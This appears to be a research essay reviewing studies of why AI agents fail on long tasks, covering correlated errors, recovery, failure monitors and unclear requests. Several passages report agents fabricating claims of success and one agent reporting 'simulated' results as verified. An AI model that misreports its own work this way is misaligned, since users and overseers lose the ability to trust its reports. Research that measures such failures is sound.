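A misreading makes many steps go wrong together, so the errors are correlated. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that on long tasks, positive correlation between errors makes the success rate fall faster than (1 − e)^n. In their appendix, they derive an upper limit on the success rate that gets lower as the correlation gets stronger.

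A two-step task shows that this is wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong in 10% of runs. If the errors are independent, both steps go wrong in 1% of runs and neither does in 81%. Now suppose a shared cause makes both go wrong in 6% of runs, while each step's error rate stays at 10%. Then only the first step goes wrong in 4% of runs, only the second in another 4%, and neither in 86%. The formula in the appendix would allow at most 78% of runs to be free of errors.

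Khanal and colleagues are right that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. But if the average number of errors stays the same, runs with many errors must be balanced by runs with few. The errors then occur in fewer runs, and more runs have none.

The same holds for longer tasks. Let the error rate ε differ from run to run, because of some shared cause such as a bad assumption or a broken tool, and let the steps within each run be otherwise independent. The chance of a run without errors is the average of (1 − ε)^n over all runs. Since (1 − ε)^n is a convex function of ε (its graph curves upward), Jensen's inequality gives

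E[(1 − ε)^n] ≥ (1 − E[ε])^n

where E means the average over runs. An agent with an error rate of 0.002 in half its runs and zero in the other half has the same average as an agent with a rate of 0.001 in every run. Over 1,000 steps, the first agent completes 57% of its runs without an error and the second only 37%.

This is a standard result in reliability engineering. A series system works only if all its parts work, just as an unforgiving task succeeds only if all its steps do. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, lecture notes from the University of Oslo, prove that if the parts of a series system are "associated", assuming independence underestimates its reliability. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, reach the same conclusion for agents whose steps are positively correlated. They also find that step errors were linked in real runs of up to 50 steps.

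Association is a stronger condition than positive correlation between each pair of steps. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) defines it as requiring that any two quantities that never decrease as the parts improve have a covariance of at least zero. A shared cause of the kind just described satisfies this. Without association, steps that are positively correlated in pairs can have a lower chance of an error-free run than independent steps. Suppose three steps each go wrong in 10% of runs. All three go wrong together in 1.1% of runs, and in the rest at most one does. Each pair of steps is then slightly positively correlated, but the chance of an error-free run is 72.2%, compared with 72.9% for independent steps.

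Khanal and colleagues also support their claim with results from ten open models on 396 tasks. They treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so it should pass 33% of long ones, but it passed 22%. Mistral Nemo also did worse than predicted on medium tasks. However, on long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. Mistral 24B, for example, passed 63% where the formula predicts about 30%. On medium tasks, six of the ten did worse than predicted. Several of the differences are within the margin of error, and the long tasks are not extended versions of the short ones, so the results are weak evidence for or against correlation.

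When success falls faster than the formula predicts, something other than a shared cause has usually changed, and the most obvious candidate is the average error rate. If each step is harder in long tasks, so that e is 0.002 on a 1,000-step task instead of 0.001, the chance of an error-free run is 14% rather than 37%. In a possible example from Khanal and colleagues, the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that stopped before completing even one subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. They interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the longest tasks have harder first subtasks, or that the agent misreads those tasks more often.

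Much of the disagreement comes from which error rate people hold fixed. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) argues that the chance of a fully correct output can be lower than independence predicts when one wrong assumption sets off a cascade of errors. That is true if the error rate comes from runs in which the agent made the right assumption, because adding a chance of the wrong assumption then lowers success, as m does in the two-cause model. It is not true if the error rate is an average over all runs, since that average already includes the cascades.

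In the example with m = 0.10 and e = 0.001, someone who judged every step against what the user wanted would find about 10% of all steps wrong. If they treated those errors as independent, they would expect about one 100-step run in 40,000 to succeed, whereas 81% succeed in the model.

Success can also fall faster if one error makes another in the same run less likely. If an agent became more careful after each error, its errors would be spread over more runs, so fewer runs would be error-free at the same average error rate.

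Correlation does lower success when the agent relies on a backup. Huseby and Dahl show that assuming independence overestimates the reliability of a system with parts in parallel, which works as long as any one part does. An agent that checks its own actions is such a system. If it gets 10% of its actions wrong and its check independently misses 10% of those errors, only 1% of its actions end up wrong. If the same false belief affects both the action and the check, the check may miss every error, leaving 10% of actions wrong.

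## What do records of failed runs show about where errors begin and how they spread?

The formula (1 − e)^n assumes that an agent's chance of error at each step doesn't depend on earlier steps. Chen and colleagues call this "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", meaning a simple baseline to compare with real runs. One of their counterexamples is Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed, and these rarely recovered. If the failures came from many small independent errors, middling results would be more common.

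### Carrying errors in long sums

The baseline fits some tasks. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked language models to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Many of the wrong answers came from "close carries", columns that add up to exactly 9 or 10. The models sometimes carried a one from a 9 or failed to carry one from a 10.

To test for independence, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. If a model has the same chance p of error at each close carry, it gets all 15 right with probability (1 − p)^15, and the number it gets right before its first error follows a geometric distribution. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate, so the test was whether the model's first errors fell where this distribution predicted. The predicted and observed positions were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B,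 though several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

The models also made misalignment errors, in which they shifted one of the numbers sideways by a few digits before adding. A single shift can distort the entire sum. Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of this kind, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carrying errors. The test of independence left misalignments out, because it used only sums that the model got right or got wrong through a close carry. Carrying errors were therefore roughly independent once the runs with a shared fault were gone, which is the structure of (1 − m)(1 − e)^n. (A misaligned number is not a misreading of the request, but it has the same place in the formula.)

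Errors in addition are unusually likely to be independent, because each carry depends on only a few nearby digits, but an agent's later steps often depend on files, plans and beliefs from much earlier in the run.

### Wrong steps come in clusters

The most detailed records of this dependence come from Rahman and colleagues, who studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench and 102 on BixBench, a collection of bioinformatics analyses. Two people independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench runs, which used models from 2025, also have a label for every step. A step counts as wrong only if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from any path to a solution.

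The table gives the rates for these two groups of runs. Its last row shows how many 30-step runs would contain no wrong step if errors were independent and occurred at the same average rate. Thirty steps is roughly the average length in both groups.

| | Software engineering | Computer use (Terminal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong steps after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
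| Wrong steps overall | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs with no wrong step | 54% | 55% |
| Same, if errors were independent | 27% | 3% |

Errors are concentrated in far fewer runs than they would be if steps failed independently, particularly in computer use. A link between neighbouring steps doesn't fully explain this. If agents had a 5.3% chance of error at every step until their first error, only 20% of 30-step runs would be error-free, but 55% actually are. Either an error leads to more errors well beyond the next step, or some tasks produce errors throughout.

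Rahman and colleagues also had language models sort 6,967 errors into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of fresh errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all errors but only 24% of first errors. Faulty reasoning and planning made up 35% of all errors but 46% of first errors. An invalid command therefore often results from a bad assumption several steps earlier. Two model judges agreed only moderately on which errors were fresh, so these percentages are less reliable than the human labels in the table.

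### Does one error cause the next?

Differences in task difficulty can make errors cluster even if no error causes another. Suppose that 19% of runs are on tasks so hard that every step has a 58% chance of error, and that agents make no errors in the other runs. A step that follows a wrong step is then wrong 58% of the time, because wrong steps occur only in the hard runs. A step that follows a correct one is wrong about 5% of the time. These are almost exactly the rates for computer use, even though no error in this example leads to another.

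The real runs rule out a mixture as extreme as this one. It would leave 81% of runs without an error instead of 55%, and most first errors in the hard runs would come at step 1, whereas the median first error on Terminal-Bench came at step 7. A milder mixture could still explain part of the clustering.

The same problem affects systems that watch a run and predict whether it will fail. Researchers often test these systems on pooled runs of different tasks, so a system can score well by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. As Wang and colleagues summarise the results, almost every comparison behind the pooled scores is between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, the systems are close to chance at predicting which attempts at the same task will fail.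 Zhao and colleagues cite a related analysis of 9,374 coding runs, in which the usual association between longer runs and failure reversed after the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs.

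Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a completely correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some errors. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so an inherited wrong total could not explain this further drop. They argue that training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a text full of errors makes another error more likely.

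The effect appeared in larger models and in frontier models that answered without reasoning first, but not in "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. It may therefore matter less for agents built on thinking models. Errors can still spread through the agent's environment. If the agent that archives customer accounts has saved its list with the numbers shifted by one row, more reasoning at each step won't help unless the agent rechecks the list.

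*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) controls for task difficulty in another way, by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. It uses data from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as Gmail and Notion. Lee kept the 515 model-task pairs in which some runs succeeded and others failed, then identified the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs for each task. After a call to any other tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside this set too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%.

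This comparison is within single runs, so differences between tasks cannot explain the effect. But an unusual tool call is not necessarily an error. An agent that opens an unusual application may need several calls to get anything useful from it. The effect was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points), so most of this persistence seems harmless.

Of these studies, the planted errors give the best evidence that one error can cause another, but the task was very artificial. Rahman and colleagues measured an 11-fold to 14-fold increase on realistic tasks. That increase reflects differences in difficulty as well as the spread of errors, so the true effect of one error on the next is probably smaller.

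### Spreading matters only if agents can recover

If any single error makes a task fail, the success rate doesn't depend on whether one error leads to others. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of error at each step until it makes its first error. It will complete 100 steps without an error in about 5% of its runs (0.97^100). Raising its chance of error after a wrong step from 3% to 40% or 100% doesn't change that figure, because the run has already failed.

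Where the agent can recover, what happens after the first error does matter. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is always in one of three states: clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has probability q of becoming contaminated by an error. A contaminated run returns to the clean state with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. In matrix form, with the states in that order, the probabilities are

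| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raising this matrix to the nth power gives the chance of each state after n steps. As an illustration, Wang and colleagues set q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 and varied r. The next table shows three cases for runs of 100 steps.

| Chance of repair at each step (r) | Errors that the agent eventually repairs | Runs that have not failed | Runs that are clean |
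|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 64% | 58% |

The second column follows from r/(r + b), the chance that a contaminated run, given enough time, is repaired before it fails. When r equals b, half of all errors are eventually repaired. The agent then does about as well as one that makes half as many errors and never repairs any, and both would avoid failure in 31% of 100-step runs. When r is 0.25, only one error in six is fatal.

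A long half-life could therefore come from very few errors or from very good repairs, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

In the model, a repair is as likely after 20 contaminated steps as after one, which is probably too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while unsuccessful attempts lasted 12. An agent that has not fixed an error quickly may therefore be working on the wrong cause.

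### How often agents recover

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, agents never solved the task in 69.5% of those with a first error. Agents recovered much more often in software runs (72%) than in terminal runs (19%), which supplied nearly three-quarters of the errors counted in the overall figure.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software work, a failing test or an error message often exposes a mistake that the agent's own reasoning has missed. However, within each of the two domains, agents that acknowledged their first error recovered about as often as agents that did not. The domains also differ in their tasks, so feedback may not explain the whole gap, and Rahman and colleagues call their recovery findings directional.

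Recovery rates also depend on what counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful terminal runs, compared with 23% in the data from Rahman and colleagues, who counted only steps that led away from every path to a solution. Agents evidently repair many small errors that the stricter definition excludes.

Zhao and colleagues argue that successful and failed runs differ mainly in how agents respond to signs of trouble. Such signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. Among the runs with these signs, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts only responses made while recovery was still possible, a period that lasts until the end of a successful run but ends early in a failed one.

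Still, agents often ignore strong evidence. In 68 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found evidence that contradicted the original error. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent whose job was to check the results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

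Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they soon returned to the same loop. Since the sample contains only failed runs, the descriptions of how agents responded are more informative than the count.

Agents also rarely stop when a run is beyond repair. Zhao and colleagues found that 82% of failed runs continued well past that point. In about a quarter of failed runs, agents mainly tried to fix the wrong problem, which used up 39% of all wasted steps.

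Fabrication played different roles in the two studies. Zhao and colleagues found false claims of success in 26% of failed terminal runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point where recovery became impossible. Wang and colleagues found that fabrication was the original fault in 26% of runs. Most of their runs were question-answering tasks, in which an agent can invent a fact at the start and build on it. In terminal work, an agent more often invents a result at the end to cover a failure.

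### Where the first error falls

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed terminal run: the decisive error, the step after which the agent did not recover, and the first visible sign of failure. The median run lasted 27 steps. Half the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half were past recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign typically appeared around step 16. In 39% of the runs, the agent had no chance to recover after the decisive error.

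In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent continued as if the command had worked and built every page in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

The early faults that Wang and colleagues traced occurred at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and a visible failure followed only after a further 67% of the run. They compared their results with human labels for the decisive step in 88 runs. The two agreed to within one step in 52 runs. In 37 runs, they placed the fault earlier than the human label, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

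The first error does not always come early, though. In the failed software runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the median first error came at step 14, and the median run had 23 steps. In their terminal runs, the median first error came at step 7, as it did in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Both teams took terminal runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer, so the match is not independent confirmation.

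Independent errors can also produce an early median. An agent with a constant 10% chance of a fatal error at each step will make one by step 7 in just over half its runs. The same agent would complete 6% of 27-step tasks, far below the 34% success rate in the data from Zhao and colleagues. But a mixture of hard and easy tasks could produce both the early median and the 34% success rate. Failed runs also get longer when agents carry on after the decisive error, which makes that error look earlier as a share of the run.

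Lee's data give some evidence against a decisive error at the start. Lee scored how closely the tools used in each run matched the usual set, from 0 to 1. For the same model on the same task, the scores of successful and failed runs did not differ detectably through the first half. By the end, there was a small but clear gap of 0.039. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually, although the late gap could also arise because agents in trouble try unusual tools.

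This test would miss most misreadings. It uses only the names of tools, and an agent that deletes the wrong customer accounts may use the same tools as one that deletes the right ones. It also leaves out the 65% of model-task pairs in which all three runs failed, and those pairs would include any misreading that recurs in every run.

Annotators found no single first mistake in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied (588 runs). The researchers describe these failures as building up through several weak decisions. Their statistics on first errors leave these runs out, so a single early error could account for at most about 57% of the failures.

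Some failures began outside the agents. Wang and colleagues searched 58 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents, and found that 26 had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators usually blamed an agent, most often the one that browsed the web.

### Finding the first error automatically

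If one early error does ruin a run, a system that could find it would be useful. Rahman and colleagues tested how well six large models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could do this. The best identified the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. The models were often close. For example, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of software runs but came within three steps in 49%. On the much shorter science runs, the best model found the exact step 63% of the time. Newer models may do better.

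Rahman and colleagues consider it much easier to tell whether a run contains an error than to find that error, but the scores only modestly support this. The researchers scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best F1 scores were 70% for software and 88% for terminal work. A judge that flagged every run would have scored 68% and 86%, because so many of the test runs had failed.

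They also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with labels for each step. Scout located first errors more accurately than the much larger models, which suggests that good examples of errors matter more for this task than general ability does. Scout also helped choose between several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for choices by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain over a single Claude attempt was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. These gains are only indirect evidence that Scout can locate errors, since choosing the best attempt requires only judging each run as a whole.

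Catching an error while the run is still in progress is harder. With only the task's name and the opening part of a run, a monitor built by Zhao and colleagues detected 18.2% of the runs that were already past recovery. With the task's core requirements as well, it detected 28.8%. The requirements helped most when an agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. They hardly helped with failures of the environment, because when the monitor detected these, it could usually do so from the agent's behaviour. Even with the requirements, it flagged fewer than one failure in ten before recovery became impossible.

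### Few of the early errors are misreadings

At most 15% of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined had a defective brief (four runs) or a task garbled by a manager agent (ten runs). All ten garbled tasks came from CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a team of specialists for each question.

The most common cause of decisive errors in the study by Zhao and colleagues was a false premise, meaning an unverified assumption about the task or its environment (30.7%). Their examples concern the environment. In one, an agent saw a message that the program "sudo", which gives a user administrator rights, was not installed. The agent understood what the user wanted but wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create a directory in the required place, so it created the directory elsewhere.

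Another 14.9% of decisive errors came from ignoring or forgetting an explicit requirement. Some of these errors, and some of the false premises, may have begun as misreadings. The two categories together make up about 46% of decisive errors, so misreadings account for at most that share and probably much less. Most of the remaining errors came from gaps in the agent's knowledge, failures to carry out a reasonable plan, and obstacles in the environment.

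Rahman and colleagues count misreading the goal as one of 11 kinds of reasoning error, which together made up 10.8% of all errors. They also had a category for guessing at an ambiguous instruction instead of asking about it, but their model judges never used it. The judges often disagreed about such narrow categories, so this is weak evidence that no agent guessed.

The failed runs with no identifiable first mistake could include more misreadings. An agent that adopted a plausible but wrong reading and carried it out competently might never take a step that looked wrong given the evidence it had. The published labels do not separate these runs from those that failed gradually for other reasons.

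Nearly all these runs also come from benchmarks, whose tasks, like METR's, leave little to misread. The question-answering runs that Wang and colleagues examined involved no human users. We therefore can't use the rarity of misreadings in these records to estimate how often an agent would misunderstand a request such as "remove the old customer records".

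## How much of agents' unreliability comes from unclear requests?

Sorting failed runs by cause depends on someone's judgement of what went wrong. Researchers can rely less on that judgement if they run the same task several times, or rewrite the request and see how much more often the agent succeeds.

Two measures describe repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

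pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Researchers then average these over all the tasks.

Suppose two agents both succeed in 70% of their runs. The first has a 30% chance of failing at random on any run of any task. Over five runs, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%, and its pass^5 is 0.7^5, or 17%. The second always misreads the same 30% of tasks and never fails for any other reason, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 70%. Retrying would eventually get the first agent through nearly every task, but it wouldn't help the second.

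Real agents fall between these extremes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. Their agent, which used GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. It failed every run on about 22% of tasks and had mixed results on about 42%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single success rate doesn't show this difference. The paper measures outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The agent that always misreads the same tasks scores 1, and the random agent scores 0.16 if it makes enough runs. A high score can therefore come from failing consistently. On Princeton's leaderboard for airline customer-service tasks,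 *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent that succeeds 32.1% of the time has a higher outcome consistency (0.69) than one that succeeds 80.8% of the time (0.65).

### Misreadings that repeat and misreadings that vary

An agent asked to "remove the old customer records" might misread "old" as "inactive for a year" in every run or only in some. If each run has an independent 30% chance of this misreading, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 17%. The agent that fails at random has the same scores, so a misreading that varies between runs looks the same as random error on these measures.

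An agent that fails a task repeatedly hasn't necessarily misread the request either. It could lack the ability to do the task, as with the METR tasks that GPT-5 always failed. The table gives an example of each case.

| | Same failure in every run | Failure in some runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The agent always takes "old" to mean inactive | The agent sometimes takes "old" to mean inactive |
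| Correct reading | The agent never works out how to use the archive | The agent occasionally files a record under the wrong name |

A model can repeat the same wrong answer because it lacks the ability to do the task. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models that accept images had to follow paths through a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. The models had trouble following the paths, so these repeated errors are weak evidence of whether they understood the instructions.

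*CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for data-science agents, shows that some faults repeat much more often than others. When an agent failed a task because of poor data science, it failed that way in all three runs 52% of the time. The figure was 36% for faulty reasoning and 8% for trouble with tools or the computing environment.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, divide the variation in results into a part between tasks and a part between runs of the same task. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share that lies between tasks:

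ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance within them. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of research and tool use, GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.30 and GPT-5 one of 0.63. More of GPT-5's failures were thus tied to particular questions. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret variance between tasks as difficulty and list ambiguous instructions as one source of variance within tasks. But a misreading that recurs in every run would count as difficulty, so neither part isolates misreading.

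There is some direct evidence of both patterns. *Consistency Amplifies* (2026) reports that 71% of Claude's failures were cases where it took the same incorrect approach in every run, which the paper calls a "consistent wrong interpretation". That label covers more than misreading the request, since an agent can know that the user wants a software bug fixed and still take the wrong approach to fixing it.

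In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. On the four deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", agents varied more in the search terms, dates and other details they entered into their tools. The overlap between runs averaged 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the other tasks. Ambiguity therefore made runs diverge, but this divergence was mostly harmless, because the overlap did not predict whether a run succeeded. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the runs that diverged did so in the first two steps, but a typical run had only two or three tool calls, which left little room to diverge later.

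Researchers can also test a repeated failure by rewording the request. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the prompt altered models' results much more than rerunning the same prompt did. Some failures that seem consistent across reruns may therefore depend on the prompt's wording. Still, a new wording might help an agent format a tool call correctly without changing how it understands the goal.

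### Making the requests in OSWorld clearer

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one possible source of unreliability at a time. They ran each OSWorld task three times under each condition and compared success in a single run (pass^1) with success in all three (pass^3).

Language models normally choose each word partly by chance. To remove this randomness, the researchers first made three small open models always choose the most likely word, and stopped other requests on the same hardware from affecting the output. The share of tasks completed on all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. With these changes, Qwen succeeded in 29.3% of single runs, so its results on many tasks still varied between runs. When each agent also had to follow one fixed plan, Qwen's share rose to 21.9%, about where it started,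 and OpenCUA's rose slightly to 18.8%, but UI-TARS-1.5's fell to 16.9%.

The researchers next changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which affected how to do the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 61.2% of tasks when the desktop stayed the same and 55.7% when two of the three runs used altered desktops. GPT-5's rate fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that could be due to chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

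To test the effect of unclear requests, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each one to state what the grading script would check. In a separate test, they kept the original requests but let the agent retry up to five times after a failure. In one version the agent learned only that its attempt had failed, and in the other a language model playing the user also explained what was wrong. The table gives success in a single run, then in all three runs. A run with retries includes all of the agent's attempts.

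| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Clarified request, one attempt | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
| Original request, retries without explanation | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
| Original request, retries with explanation | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

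In single runs, clarification eliminated about a quarter of GPT-5's failures and about a tenth of Claude's and Kimi's. These shares are the most direct estimate of how much unclear requests matter on this benchmark, at least for models from 2025 and early 2026. They include misreadings that repeat across runs and misreadings that vary, since a clear request should prevent both.

For GPT-5, one attempt at a clarified request worked better than up to six attempts at the original. For Claude, the two worked about equally well. Kimi did better with retries, by 7 percentage points in single runs and 11 in success on all three runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that resolving ambiguity can be more effective than repeated attempts alone, which holds for GPT-5 but not for Kimi. Kimi's results on the original requests also varied the most from run to run, as one would expect if more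 of its failures were random and a second attempt could fix them.

Retries can also fix misreadings, because the agent learns that its first attempt failed. One task asked the agent to add a note to a slide, and Kimi added a comment where the grader expected speaker notes. An agent told only that this was wrong may well try speaker notes next. With a real user, the agent wouldn't learn of the mistake until the user looked at the slide and complained.

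Explanations raised single-run success by 4 to 10 percentage points compared with bare retries. But they could correct ordinary step errors as well as clear up ambiguity, because the simulated user could see the grading information and name the exact values or files that were wrong. This may be why explanations helped Kimi so much more than a clear request did.

Another problem is that the clarified requests were written with knowledge of the grading script. One original task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but the script accepted exactly three, so the clarified request asked for three. The agents that had listed five had not misread the original. In another case, the user asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off dimming, but the script checked a different setting and marked the task wrong. Other rewrites made the task easier as well as clearer.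 When a request to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a table was rewritten to specify which web page to use, which six columns to fill and where to find the link to a paper, success rose from 0% to 100%.

The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten requests by hand, 20 because the rewrite had made the task impossible and five because it gave the answer away. They looked for such cases by checking for large changes in GPT-5's and Claude's success rates, so smaller distortions probably remain. Overall, the gains from clarification probably overstate how often these agents misread OSWorld's requests.

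Some of the requests were genuinely ambiguous, though. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could apply to the open document or to every future document. GPT-5 changed only the open one. It succeeded after the simulated user explained that the setting should be global.

Much of the unreliability remained after the requests were clarified, with GPT-5 failing in 32% of runs, Claude in 27% and Kimi in 45%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then gave the agents advice and plans drawn from their earlier runs of the same clarified tasks. After two rounds, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude. Some of the remaining failures therefore came from choosing a poor approach to a task the agent had understood.

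### Removing details from clear requests

The opposite experiment is to take requests that agents can handle and make them less clear. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find important details in requests and remove one or two at a time. A detail might be the goal, a constraint such as a spending limit, the source of the data, or background knowledge. For example, they took a request to calculate employees' total earnings from attendance and salary files and removed the instruction to calculate anything. The agent still had the names of both files and of the spreadsheet to create.

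The 285 altered requests come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (tool use), TheAgentCompany (a simulated software company), and SWE-Bench Pro (difficult software issues). The table gives average pass@3 across models. The last column shows results when agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the missing details.

| | Full request | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed |
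|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds, so the 52-point drop on MCP-Atlas comes from tasks that agents failed in all three runs. If missing details had only made agents guess differently from run to run, many of these tasks would still have had one success. The drop on SWE-Bench Pro may be smaller because agents can learn a lot by reading the code.

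Pu and colleagues also sorted the altered requests by how trial runs turned out. They called a request outcome-critical if every trial failed, divergent if results varied and at least one trial succeeded, and benign if every trial succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tasks. With details missing, its pass@3 was 14% on outcome-critical requests, 73% on divergent ones and 90% on benign ones. These differences partly reflect the sorting method, because the classes were based on success in trial runs.

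Before choosing the final set, the researchers sorted 233 altered requests from TheAgentCompany. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign, so missing details led to repeated failure much more often than to varying results. Lack of ability inflates the outcome-critical count, though, because none of the reference models could complete four of the original 13 tasks even with every detail.

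The other 18 requests had become new tasks. If a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users, an agent can complete it in every run without noticing that anything is missing. Pu and colleagues left these requests out of the benchmark because they were valid tasks, but an agent that completes one still has not done what the user wanted.

Vague details lowered the success rate more than missing ones. When Pu and colleagues deleted details from the 233 requests, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 29.6%. When they instead replaced the same kinds of detail with phrases like "the file", its pass@3 was 19.2%. They suggest that a missing detail is easier to notice, whereas a vague phrase can lead an agent to make a wrong assumption confidently. If so, a request like "remove the old customer records" is particularly risky, because "old" seems to specify which records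 the user means.

LHAW measures missing information, which overlaps with misreading but is not the same. Pu and colleagues exclude requests that have several valid interpretations. An agent that can't find a file because nobody named it may also have understood the goal well. The researchers chose how many requests of each class to include, so the benchmark's proportions can't be used to estimate how often real users leave out something essential.

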